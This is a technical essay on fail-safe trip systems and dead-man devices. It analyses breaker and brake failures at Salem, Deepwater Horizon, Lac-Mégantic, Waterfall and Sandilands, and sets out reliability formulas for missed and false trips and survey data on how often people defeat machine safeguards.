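The regulator's consultant, Franklin Research Center, found several causes that had built up together: dirt, wear, too little lubrication, nicks in the latch surfaces and more frequent use than the designers intended. NRC staff concluded that wear was the main cause and that poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated it. Westinghouse also blamed maintenance and cleared its own design and manufacture, which is too generous because the consultant found rough latch surfaces on the original parts, and Westinghouse had started honing those surfaces by hand in 1973. Nobody could reproduce the sticking, because staff had lubricated the available failed parts soon after the event.

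Westinghouse had known about the risk for nine years. In December 1973, a breaker at the H. B. Robinson plant failed a routine test because of friction in the same attachment. In February 1974, the company recommended cleaning, inspecting and lightly lubricating the breakers, at first every six months. Salem had done no preventive maintenance on its breakers since installing them. Staff there used an equipment list to decide which jobs needed quality checks, and the breakers were not on it. The work orders for the January repairs classed the breakers as unrelated to safety.

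Robinson, Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island and St. Lucie had all reported failures of one breaker. None of these failures prevented an automatic trip, but each was a warning of a common-cause failure, because the two breakers at each plant had the same kind of latch and could get dirty and worn in the same way. The right response was to find out how close the other breaker was to sticking, rather than to take the failure as proof that having two breakers worked.

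Salem's tests did too little to show whether the automatic trip would work. Staff tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment only once every two months. They also opened the breakers every week with the shunt coil, which added wear but did not test the automatic trip. A manual trip was no better as a test, because it operated both the shunt coil and the undervoltage attachment and would succeed if either one worked.

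### Two different ways to trip

In July 1983 the NRC sent all reactor owners *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, known as Generic Letter 83-28. "ATWS" stands for anticipated transient without scram, a foreseeable upset in which the reactor should trip but doesn't. The letter covered the review of each trip before restart, the classification of safety equipment, testing after maintenance and the reliability of the trip system.

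Its main hardware change was to make the automatic signal operate the shunt coil as well. The protection system usually keeps a small relay energized. When the trip signal removes the voltage, the relay releases and closes a contact that sends battery current to the shunt coil. The same loss of voltage releases the undervoltage latch, so the breaker now has both an energize-to-trip and a de-energize-to-trip automatic path.

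The two paths fail for different reasons. The undervoltage attachment can still open the breaker if the shunt coil's battery is dead, and if the undervoltage latch sticks, the shunt coil can open it, as it did at Salem. A third undervoltage attachment would have given much less protection, because it would have collected dirt at the same rate as the other two. The letter also required plants to test the two attachments separately. Without separate tests, one could fail unnoticed.

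William Kerr, a member of the committee that advises the regulator on reactor safety, asked how the proposed fix matched the problem. According to NRC minutes, he pointed out that the task force had blamed the failure on poor maintenance and poor management, yet had proposed a different kind of trip as a principal remedy. His objection was fair, since a plant that neglects its latches can also neglect its shunt coils and batteries.

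In October 1985, a false low-flow signal called for a trip at Unit 2 of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, and one of the two breakers failed to open. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 85-02*, by Foley, Dean and Hennick, reproduces the regulator's account. The manufacturer had refurbished both breakers only four months earlier and fitted new undervoltage attachments. Each attachment was supposed to lift with a force of at least 50 ounces, 30 to move the trip bar and 20 in reserve. After about 75 operations, the reserve on the failed breaker had fallen to 5 ounces or less. The second breaker opened when the signal came, but five days later it also failed the test for reserve force.

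So new parts and recent servicing had not kept the attachments reliable, and both had weakened at the same time. Cook Unit 2 had not yet connected its shunt coils to the automatic signal. Neglect made matters worse at Salem, but the attachment had little force to spare even when maintained, and a second method of tripping addresses that weakness.

The later record supports the change, though the effect of the shunt coils can't be separated from that of better maintenance. NRC's supplement *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reports a staff review of breaker failures from 1986 to early 1991. The review found several cases in which only one attachment had failed, and one in which both had failed to open a breaker. After the review, another breaker failed to open fully in a routine test. Based on this evidence, the regulator dropped its earlier demands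 that the breakers be life-tested and replaced on a schedule.

In each of those two breakers, both attachments act on the same mechanism, so a jam there can stop either from opening the breaker. Lundteigen describes a similar compromise offshore, where the process shutdown and emergency shutdown systems sometimes share a valve but have separate solenoids. Either system can close the valve if the other's solenoid fails, but neither can if the valve is stuck. A designer adding a second trip method should therefore trace both paths to the end to find any part they share. At Salem, the last step in the revised emergency procedure was for a worker to cut the supply further back by switching off the motor-generator sets that powered the rod drives.

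A second path also adds ways to trip by mistake, and its battery, like any energize-to-trip supply, needs an alarm. The second path is easiest to justify where a missed trip could be disastrous and the main trip depends on a part that tends to stick.

### Deepwater Horizon's "deadman"

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had an emergency trip that was triggered by a loss of power from the rig but needed battery power to work. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves and steel rams, sat on top of the well on the seabed. If the stack lost electricity, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig all at once, an automatic function called the "deadman" was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that would cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Fluid stored under pressure drove the ram, and batteries in two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, powered the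 electronics and solenoid valves that released the fluid.

The rig exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The US Chemical Safety Board examined the deadman in the second volume of its investigation report, *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), and found wiring faults in both pods. In the blue pod, a fault had drained a battery and left the pod unable to act. In the yellow pod, a critical solenoid valve had one of its two coils wired backwards, so the coils would have cancelled each other out. But a battery in that pod had also run down, which probably kept one coil from switching on and let the other open the valve, so the trip apparently worked.

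The Board concluded that the ram probably closed that night but could not seal the well because the pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. An earlier forensic study for the US government concluded that the ram most likely closed on April 22, when a remotely operated vehicle set off a different trigger. On either account, the deadman had become far less dependable than a system with two pods should have been, and nobody knew because the flat batteries had not caused a trip. Batteries like these need their charge checked under load, and the two coils need separate tests for the same reason Salem's two attachments did.

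### Lac-Mégantic's leaking brakes

In the 2013 accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, air pressure held the locomotive brakes on, and the brakes released as the air leaked away. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reconstructed the accident in railway investigation report R13D0054 (2014). On the evening of July 5, a driver working alone parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town. He set seven hand brakes, too few to hold the train, and tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not reveal the shortfall. He left one locomotive running, and its compressor kept those air brakes supplied.

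Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire, shut down the engine and switched off its electrical breakers. With the compressor stopped, the air leaked away and the locomotive brakes weakened. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town at about 65 miles an hour, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The tank cars had automatic brakes descended from Westinghouse's, which apply when pressure falls in the pipe along the train. The driver had not applied them, and a leak can be too slow to set them off, because their valves tolerate small losses in normal running. The Board found that the lead locomotive's safety control could have set the brakes on the whole train when the locomotive lost power, but it was not wired to do so. If it had been, the firefighters would have applied the cars' brakes by switching off the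 breakers.

Even those brakes would have relied on air stored in each car, which also leaks away in time, so a parked train needs enough hand brakes to hold it without any air. Heavy lorries avoid this problem by using a spring to apply the parking brake and air pressure to release it, so the brake stays on if a parked lorry loses its air.

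## Calculating missed trips and false trips

The lorry's spring brake also comes on if an air hose bursts in traffic, so its designer has to estimate how often that will happen and decide whether the protection is worth it. Engineers weigh two numbers. The average probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system misses a trip when a dangerous condition arises, averaged over the time between tests. The false-trip rate is the number of trips per year when nothing is wrong.

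The rate of the accidents that a trip is meant to prevent equals the probability that the trip fails when needed, multiplied by how often the dangerous condition arises. If the pressure in a vessel passes its limit once in ten years and the trip fails one time in a hundred, the vessel will be over its limit with no working trip about once in 1,000 years.

IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum false-trip rate for each safety function. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that the standard gives no formula for calculating this rate. Its parent standard, IEC 61508, doesn't give one either. Ye, a safety consultant, says engineers are often preoccupied with missed trips and unfamiliar with how to calculate false-trip rates.

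### Voting

A channel is a set of parts that can call for a trip by itself, such as a pressure transmitter and its wiring. Designers often install more than one and choose how many must agree before the plant trips:

- **One of one:** there is a single channel, and it decides alone.
- **One of two:** either channel can trip the plant.
- **Two of three:** any two channels together can trip the plant.

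Extra channels don't reduce missed trips and false trips equally. In Ye's example of two shutoff valves in series, one valve can stick open without harm, but either can stop the flow by closing when it shouldn't. One-of-two voting therefore tolerates one channel that fails to trip but none that trips falsely. Two-of-three voting tolerates one failure of either kind, which is why plants are willing to pay for a third channel.

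### The formulas

Ye's formulas need five quantities:

- **λD** is the rate, per hour, at which one channel develops a dangerous fault that stays hidden until a test.
- **λS** is the rate, per hour, at which one channel fails in a way that calls for a false trip.
- **T** is the number of hours between proof tests, which are deliberate tests for hidden faults.
- **R** is the average number of hours that a channel stays out of action after a fault that people notice.
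- **β** is the common-cause share, the fraction of failures that disable all the channels together.

| Voting | Average probability of a missed trip | False trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | λD × T / 2 | λS |
| One of two | ((1 − β) × λD × T)² / 3 + β × λD × T / 2 | 2 × λS |
| Two of three | ((1 − β) × λD × T)² + β × λD × T / 2 | 6 × (1 − β)² × λS² × R + β × λS |

With one channel, a hidden fault appears on average halfway through the test interval and lasts for the other half, which gives T / 2. One-of-two voting misses a trip only when both channels have failed. The chance that both have failed grows with the square of the time since the last test, and averaging that square over the interval gives the division by three. Two-of-three voting misses a trip when any two channels have failed. Three channels make three pairs, so the result is three times as large as for one-of-two.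 *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the same expressions without the common-cause terms.

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the false-trip rate for two of three in a similar way in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. Any of the three channels may fail first, at a combined rate of 3 × λS. One of the other two must then fail before somebody repairs the first, with a probability of 2 × λS × R. Multiplying the two gives 6 × λS² × R. The repair time, R, replaces the test interval because people normally notice a channel that is calling for a trip.

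These are approximations. They assume identical channels, tests that find every fault, and failures rare enough that λD × T is far below 1.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real product. Each channel fails five times per million hours. Under de-energize to trip, 80% of failures cause a false trip and 20% leave a hidden dangerous fault. Under energize to trip, the split is reversed. Staff test the channels once a year (every 8,760 hours), a repair takes 24 hours, and the common-cause share is 10%.

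For a single de-energize-to-trip channel, λD is one per million hours and λS is four per million hours. If the channel is tested once a year, its average probability of missing a trip is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. It trips falsely once every 250,000 hours on average, which is about 29 years.

| Design | Voting | Probability of a missed trip | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
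| De-energize to trip | One of one | 0.0044 | 29 years |
| De-energize to trip | One of two | 0.00046 | 14 years |
| De-energize to trip | Two of three | 0.00050 | 284 years |
| Energize to trip, perfect power supply | One of one | 0.0175 | 114 years |
| Energize to trip, supply unavailable 0.1% of the time | One of one | 0.0185 | 114 years |
| Energize to trip, same imperfect supply | One of two | 0.0031 | 57 years |

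A single energize-to-trip channel misses about four times as many trips as a single de-energize-to-trip channel and causes a quarter as many false ones. If the dangerous condition arises once in ten years, the de-energize-to-trip channel misses it about once in 2,300 years and the energize-to-trip channel about once in 540. Under IEC 61511, which grades safety functions in tenfold bands, the de-energize-to-trip channel meets the numerical target for level 2 (0.001 to 0.01), while the energize-to-trip channel reaches only level 1 (0.01 to 0.1).

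In the last row, two energize-to-trip channels have fewer missed trips and fewer false trips than a single de-energize-to-trip channel, even with the imperfect supply. They need twice the equipment, and a third of their remaining missed trips come from the supply they share. Still, a designer who can't tolerate false trips can use a second channel to recover much of the safety lost by choosing energize to trip. These numbers don't reflect Foord and Howard's objection that energize to trip is more complex and easier to get wrong.

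### How the assumptions drive the results

The fourfold difference between the single channels comes from the 80/20 split. With an even split, the two designs would differ only by the power supply. The 90/10 split for relays in the previous section would make the difference ninefold. Ending both loops in a valve narrows the difference, because most valve faults prevent a trip under either design. If the valve develops two hidden dangerous faults per million hours, it adds about 0.0088 to each result, and energize to trip is then only about twice as likely to miss a trip.

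The power supply matters more than its small entry in the table suggests. Adding 0.001 assumes that the supply fails independently of the dangerous condition. Rushton, in *The Selection of Trip System Configuration*, mentions the further complication that a common cause can produce both the demand and the trip's failure. If power cuts caused one dangerous condition in ten, an energize-to-trip system without backup power would miss at least one trip in ten, however many channels it had.

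Power cuts also make the 29-year figure too high, since every cut trips a de-energize-to-trip system. A supply that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If those hours came as one outage, the system would trip once a year. Many such trips would add little disruption, because the outage would have stopped most of the plant anyway.

Common-cause failures dominate the results for designs with several channels. They account for about 95% of the missed trips in the one-of-two design. Without them, that design's probability of a missed trip would fall from 0.00046 to 0.000026, and two-of-three voting would give one false trip in about 50,000 years. That last figure is not credible, because duplicate parts can fail at the same time, as two latches did at Salem when both stuck.

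The 284-year figure comes almost entirely from the assumed 10% common-cause share. Lundteigen and Rausand compare several published methods, and one of them, the Norwegian PDS method, doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting. With the same inputs, it would give about 143 years. They also warn that the common-cause share may differ between false trips and missed trips because the causes differ. For example, a jammed actuator stops a valve from closing but can't make it close early.

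Voting also does little to prevent false trips that begin outside the equipment, because detectors watching the same area will probably all respond to the same source. Lundteigen and Rausand mention a flame detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire, and one that correctly detects a flame from welding.

### What a false trip costs

A plant may have hundreds of trip systems, so false trips can be frequent even if each system causes only one in 29 years. Two hundred single-channel systems like the one in the example would cause about seven false trips a year. One-of-two voting would raise that to 14, and two-of-three voting would reduce it to fewer than one.

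False trips stop production. Rushton notes that modern plants pass heat and materials between processes, so a trip in one can set off trips in others. Each stop and start also strains equipment. For example, repeated pressure drops strain the hydrocracker's lining. Some false trips are dangerous in themselves. The driver is less safe when an airbag inflates by mistake on the motorway, even though the airbag has gone to its tripped state.

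Restarting is dangerous too. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board repeats an industry estimate that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. The estimate comes from a 1995 handbook that relied on 1992 loss data, so it is a weak basis for a present-day calculation. The board's own cases up to 2005 are stronger evidence of severity than of frequency. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2005), only three of 38 major incidents happened while continuous processes were starting up, but those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

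During startup, crews do many tasks at once and run many normally automatic systems by hand (CSB, 2005). In 2001, workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, had mechanical trouble while trying to start a production unit. They diverted an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic to a waste tank, where it gave off gas and plugged the vent. About 12 hours later, workers began opening the tank's cover, which blew off and killed three of them. None of this evidence separates restarts after false trips from other startups, and restarting a plant that stopped an hour ago may be safer than starting one after months of rebuilding.

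Rushton chooses the voting arrangement with the lowest total annual cost of equipment, missed trips and false trips. The next table applies this method to the de-energize-to-trip designs, again with invented figures. A channel costs $2,000 a year, an accident costs $50 million, a false trip costs $200,000, and the dangerous condition arises once in ten years. The table leaves out the cost of genuine trips, which is almost the same under all three designs.

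| Voting | Equipment | Missed trips | False trips | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | $2,000 | $21,900 | $7,000 | $30,900 |
| One of two | $4,000 | $2,300 | $14,000 | $20,300 |
| Two of three | $6,000 | $2,500 | $700 | $9,200 |

Two of three is clearly cheaper here, but one of two would be cheaper if a false trip cost less than about $33,000. Rushton accepts that designers often lack the data for an exact answer and suggests they work out what costs would justify a given choice, then ask whether those costs are believable. For serious hazards, the required reliability may come before the cost comparison.

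A price per false trip doesn't account for operators' loss of trust. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a trip may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Rushton makes a similar point about plants with many single-channel trips, where operators can come to regard every trip as a nuisance if false trips are frequent. A design that looks safer on paper because it trips readily can therefore be less safe in use, since a bypassed trip gives no protection.

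### How often people defeat protective devices

Germany's accident insurers have twice tried to measure how often people defeat guards and similar protective devices on machines. Neither survey covered trips in process plants. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes the earlier survey, which covered metalworking companies. Safety inspectors and engineers returned 940 short questionnaires. On average, they estimated that people had defeated 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily.

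Inspectors also analysed 202 defeated devices they had found or heard about on their visits, and asked the operators for their views. These cases help explain why people defeat devices, but not how often they do it. Operators rated the added danger much lower than the inspectors did. Often the operators couldn't see the work properly with the guard in place, and some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a device.

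The later survey ran from 2020 to 2022 and had 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, published the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. On average, respondents estimated that people defeated safeguards temporarily on 17.2% of machines and permanently on 10%.

The fall from 37% to about 27% doesn't show that defeating protective devices became less common. HVBG, then the insurers' federation, announced the first figure as a share of machines, but the questionnaire, reproduced by DGUV, asked about protective devices, and a machine can have several. The later survey also covered more industries, and its estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, which may be true, but the two surveys can't confirm it.

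Both sets of percentages are estimates by people who work in safety, not counts. The later survey recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people already concerned about the subject were probably more likely to answer. But workers hide what they have done from safety staff, which would lower the estimates. "About a quarter of machines" is a fair reading, but a difference of a few percentage points means little.

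The survey gives better evidence on when people defeat safeguards. Respondents most often named clearing faults (63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%), when a worker needs to see the machine move. Movable guards had the worst result, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeated them frequently or permanently. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, pressure mats and two-hand controls (which run the machine only while both hands are on the buttons). DGUV attributes the lower figure to these devices getting in the way less.

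Of the respondents, 50.7% said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. The same people reported both the tolerance and the accidents, and firms with more dangerous machines might have more of both, so we can't tell from these figures how many accidents stricter managers would prevent.

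None of the survey's 16 questions was about false trips. The link between false trips and bypassing therefore rests on the judgement of engineers such as Ye and Rushton, supported by the survey's more general finding that people defeat protection that obstructs their work. Even a little bypassing would outweigh the differences between voting designs. If a plant left one trip in ten permanently bypassed, the average probability of a missed trip across the plant would be above 0.1, whether each trip had one channel or three.

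### Proof tests

The formulas assume that staff test the system on time and find every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons real tests don't meet these assumptions. Some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, work only once. Staff can't test others in the usual way while the plant runs, or can test them only by exposing workers to pressure or toxic material. A test may also miss a dead channel because the other channel worked.

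Testing twelve times as often would cut the calculated probability to a twelfth. Rushton warns that frequent tests introduce errors, particularly forgetting to re-arm the trip. A single channel also gives no protection during a test that takes it out of service. Two-of-three voting avoids this problem because staff can put the channel under test into its tripped state, and either of the other two can then trip the plant.

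The next table changes one assumption at a time for the single de-energize-to-trip channel. The figures are still illustrative.

| Change | Probability of a missed trip |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 |
| Monthly tests that take no time | 0.0004 |
| Monthly tests that each disable the trip for two hours | 0.0031 |
| Yearly tests that find 80% of faults; the rest wait for an overhaul every ten years | 0.012 |
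| A bypass for 72 hours each year | 0.013 |
| A bypass for one month each year | 0.087 |

Tests must also be much more frequent than real demands. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* explains that the aim is to find a fault by testing before it shows up in an emergency. If a trip has to act several times a year, a yearly test comes too late to help, and the formulas above no longer apply.

### Time-limited bypasses

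Plants need bypasses so that staff can test and repair instruments without stopping production. IEC 61511 requires the plant to set a maximum bypass time and to provide other protection during the bypass. Ed Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that the limit should match the repair or test time used in the reliability calculation. A common figure is 72 hours, which he says engineers chose so that a fault at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon could wait for Monday's day shift.

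The other protection is often a person who watches a second instrument. Marszal says that the instructions must specify which reading to watch, at what value to act and what to do, and that somebody must check that the person has enough time to act. He recommends a written request, a risk assessment and approvals before each bypass, with a record that stays open until somebody closes it.

According to the standard's rules, quoted in Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky*, bypass switches need a key, a password or similar protection against unauthorized use, and the operators' display may show which functions are bypassed. According to a note, designers can also consider enforcing time limits and capping the number of bypasses active at once. Elliott and Marszal both work for companies that sell software for managing bypasses (Schneider Electric in Elliott's case), but the requirements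 they quote come from the standard.

Leaving automatic time limits to a note is a weakness. A limit that exists only in a procedure depends on somebody remembering to remove the bypass, as a kill switch depends on somebody pressing it. An automatic limit restores the protection even if everyone forgets the bypass. However, a transmitter still under repair may trip the plant as soon as the bypass ends. The system should therefore warn people well beforehand and let an authorized person extend the bypass for a fixed period, reassessing the risk each time.

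### Resetting after a trip

A latch helps only if the person resetting it first finds out why the system tripped and whether every part of it worked. After a successful shutdown, it is easy to skip checking whether every part worked, as happened at Salem. The records of a false trip can also be useful, since they show which valves closed and how quickly.

If the reset circuit responds to a button that is held down, somebody can tape the button in place and turn every trip into a brief pause. Designers can prevent this by making the circuit respond only when a person presses and releases the button.

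CSB recommends preparing for the restart with a thorough safety review and written procedures specific to starting up after an emergency shutdown. Crews should also confirm that no bypass remains from the repair. CSB warns against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting a startup, when a crew that has just lost several hours' production will be most tempted to do it.

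## Choosing a signal that proves an operator is fit to act

A reset button that somebody has taped down gives the circuit the same signal as a finger. Dead-man devices have the same weakness, because the circuit responds to a force, a cord or a button press and not to the operator's condition. Anyone choosing or judging such a device has to settle what its signal proves. The possible answers, from weakest to strongest, are:

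1. Something is pressing the control.
2. A person is present.
3. The person is conscious.
4. The person is attending to the task.

All four are usually true when a healthy driver holds a lever, but the lever proves only that something is pressing it, since a sandbag could hold it down just as well. Stronger proof usually requires more effort from the operator or interrupts the work more often. How much proof a machine needs depends on what can go wrong with it.

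### Controls that the operator holds or wears

The simplest device is a spring-loaded handle or pedal, like the dead-man's handle on early electric trains. It works well when the operator falls away from the control or leaves it, but it may not work when the operator collapses onto it. A stiffer spring would help, but the operator still has to be able to hold the control down for hours.

Some trains have a dead-man pedal that the driver must hold within a middle range of pressure. Too little or too much pressure trips the brakes, so the train stops if the driver's foot slips off or if the driver slumps with their full weight on the pedal. The design relies on an unconscious driver's leg seldom pressing with a force inside the range. A narrow range tires the driver and causes false trips, but a wide one may include the resting weight of a leg. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded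 in investigation 2001002, into an accident involving an express train, that the weight of the lower leg can sometimes hold a pedal at the correct pressure, whether or not the driver is incapacitated.

A technician who programs an industrial robot from inside its safety fence carries a control box with a three-position enabling switch under the fingers. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch half-pressed, and it stops if they let go or squeeze hard. A hard squeeze stops the robot because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it, and an electric shock can also make the hand clench. The technician must then release the switch completely before the half-pressed position will work again, so that the robot can't start moving as their fingers relax.

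A squeeze switch is better evidence that the operator is conscious than a pedal is, because a limp hand normally lets go, while gravity can hold a limp foot on a pedal. A technician can still hold the switch correctly while looking the wrong way.

A boat's lanyard works by distance. One end clips to the helmsman's leg or life jacket and the other to a switch, so a helmsman who goes overboard pulls the cord out and stops the engine. This prevents the boat from running on without them or circling back and hitting them. But if the helmsman faints in the seat, the cord isn't pulled out and the boat keeps going. A cord worn round the wrist may slip off without stopping the engine, and one clipped to the boat stays connected even when the helmsman goes overboard.

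### The US mower rule

A mower's lever also gives only weak proof of the user's condition, but it suits the mower's main danger. It needs to show that a hand is on the handle, and therefore not near the blade, rather than that the user is alert. People normally let go of the handle before they reach under the deck to clear wet grass, and the blade, which must by law stop within three seconds, should have stopped before the hand gets there. The U.S. rule, which has applied to new walk-behind mowers since 1982, also requires a separate manual action before a stopped blade can restart.

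Before the rule took effect, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that power mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year. American emergency departments treated roughly 75,000 mower injuries a year in the early 2000s. Comparing these figures doesn't show how well the rule worked, because the earlier one covers only blade contact, while the later one covers all mower injuries, including those from stones thrown into people's eyes and from accidents with riding mowers, which the rule doesn't cover.

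A fair comparison would need the number of blade injuries per walk-behind mower in use, with mowers made before and after the rule counted separately, since people keep old mowers for years. Even that would not isolate the lever's effect, because the same rule set requirements for the shields that keep feet away from the blade. The totals therefore can't show how many injuries the lever prevented, and the case for it rests mainly on how it works.

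### Vigilance devices

A slumped body can hold a pedal down, so a vigilance device tests whether the driver can respond to an alarm. A typical device waits for a set time, shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes. Pressing a button restarts the cycle. In a task-linked system, ordinary use of the controls also restarts it, so a busy driver seldom has to answer the alarm.

Each response to a vigilance device is good evidence that the driver was conscious at that moment. It is weaker evidence that the driver will be conscious over the following minute, and it doesn't show that the driver is attending to the track. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* describes an example from December 2019. The vigilance device on train 7MP5 showed a light after 40 seconds without any input, sounded an alarm 10 seconds later, and would then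 apply the emergency brakes if the driver still didn't respond. The device worked as designed and the driver kept responding, but he was fatigued and not attending to the signals, and his train collided with another.

The driver took longer and longer to answer the alarms in the 35 minutes before he passed the last signal. The device accepted any answer that came in time, however slow. A system that tracked response times could have used the increasing delay as a warning, although a driver may also answer slowly because the track ahead needs attention.

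In investigation 2001002, the ATSB warned that vigilance devices might be less effective on city railways because trains run close together and drivers already have a lot to do. A train can reach the next hazard before the timer runs out, so the time allowed between responses matters as much as the response itself.

### Waterfall, 2003

On January 31, 2003, a four-car Tangara commuter train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear cab. The NSW Ministry of Transport's investigation report, *Waterfall*, reconstructs the next minute and a half from signalling records and computer simulations, because nobody had yet switched on the train's data loggers. The train pulled away normally, but shortly after it cleared the platform, the power went to maximum and stayed there.

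About 70 seconds later, the train entered a left-hand curve at about 117 km/h. The speed limit was 60 km/h, and the train could stay upright only up to about 110 km/h. It rolled over and struck a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

The driver had severe heart disease, and the investigators thought it highly probable that he was incapacitated before the train reached the curve. Even setting aside the medical evidence, they saw strong evidence of fatigue and possible microsleeps, since he had just returned to early shifts after a five-week holiday. In either case, the dead-man system should have stopped the train.

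A Tangara driver could satisfy the dead-man system by keeping the power controller's handle twisted or by holding a pedal in its middle position with one or both feet. If the driver did neither, the system cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.

The driver was probably using the pedal. On his train and five others, investigators found that setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kilograms. Once set, it didn't release until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The railway had never specified a minimum release force. A low holding force makes a long shift more comfortable, but it also makes it easier for a limp leg to keep the train running.

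To test this, the investigators put three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight in a simulator and had them act unconscious. A person heavier than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal in place with the weight of their legs alone, if both feet were forward against the wall of the footwell. One foot was enough with the legs crossed. Some volunteers also held the twist handle in place, but not reliably. The investigators repeated some of the tests in an unused cab of a moving train and got matching results. The tests showed that holding the pedal required no effort, although the volunteers were only pretending to be unconscious.

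The State Rail Authority, which ran the train, had known about the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, the year Tangaras entered service, one of its instructors reported that the weight of his legs held the pedal down if he put his feet at the front. The manufacturer, Goninan, said in December 1990 that it couldn't reproduce this. Three months later, it accepted that the fault was theoretically possible, but only for drivers over 115 kilograms; the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118.

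World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that covered the public inquiry, reported further warnings. A witness named Anderson testified that he had warned about the problem with Tangara trains in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a vigilance device. He said a rail steering committee had dismissed the idea because it believed the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The later tests on a moving train, which the committee could have run in the 1990s, are evidence against that belief.

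Drivers checked the railway's pedals every day, and maintenance staff pressed each one every 90 days to see whether an indicator light came on. The pedal on the wrecked train passed its functional test after the accident. These checks showed that the circuit responded to the pedal, but the main doubt was whether an unconscious driver would release it.

Trust in the device also weakened medical screening. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that the railway's medical procedures relied on the assumption that the dead-man system was infallible. The driver was obese and had high blood fats, and a more rigorous medical examination would very probably have led to further tests.

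The guard was supposed to be another defence, and he had an emergency brake valve in his cab. But his presence on the train didn't prove that he was watching its speed, just as a foot on the pedal didn't prove that the driver was conscious. He told the inquiry that he realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late. He was probably very tired, nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver.

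Goninan's lawyers argued that no foot pedal can be free of limitations and that the railway's specification hadn't asked for a pedal without them. The first point is fair and is a good reason to require a different kind of signal as well. A study for the public inquiry concluded that a vigilance device with the settings used on Sydney's double-deck intercity trains would have prevented the accident by slowing the train below its overturning speed. The NSW Ministry of Transport accepted this, but warned that on another stretch of line a train could get into danger before the shortest vigilance cycle ended. It therefore didn't regard vigilance control as a fully reliable substitute for a dead-man system.

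Sydney's trains later received task-linked vigilance devices. The public inquiry also recommended automatic train protection, which slows a speeding train whatever the driver does, but this took much longer to introduce. By March 2020, the system was protecting passengers on only part of the network, according to *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) from ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator. The regulator reported that work on the Tangaras was forecast to finish in September 2022, more than 19 years after the accident.

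### Sandilands, 2016

Just after 6 a.m. on November 9, 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, a tram carrying 69 passengers left a tunnel near Sandilands junction in Croydon, south London, at 78 km/h. It entered the curve ahead, which had a limit of 20 km/h, at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven people and seriously injuring 19. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) calculated that the tram would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h. RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) examines both the driver's actions and the device that should have detected his incapacity.

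The driver controlled the tram with a single lever, which he had to keep pressed down. This took a force of between 5.5 and 8.5 newtons, less than the weight of a kilogram. If he let the lever rise, an alarm sounded for four seconds, and then the emergency brakes came on unless he pressed it down again. Investigators tested the device after the accident and found it working. They concluded that he must have kept the lever down throughout, and noted that the weight of an arm can be enough to hold it down.

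RAIB thought the driver had most likely lost awareness of his task, possibly in a microsleep. The tram had just run for about 49 seconds on a straight stretch where he had little to do, the longest such stretch on the network. He didn't brake at his usual point, about 340 metres before the curve. About eight seconds later he moved the lever into the braking range and back within about a second. He braked properly only after leaving the tunnel, 57 metres before the speed-limit sign. He may have regained awareness confused about where he was and which way he was going.

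For part of the approach, the driver was conscious enough to work the controls. Any device that checks for signs of life would have difficulty detecting that such a driver is unfit to act. A vigilance timer set like the one at Jumperkine would barely have reached its audible alarm after 49 seconds without input, and moving the lever could have restarted a task-linked timer.

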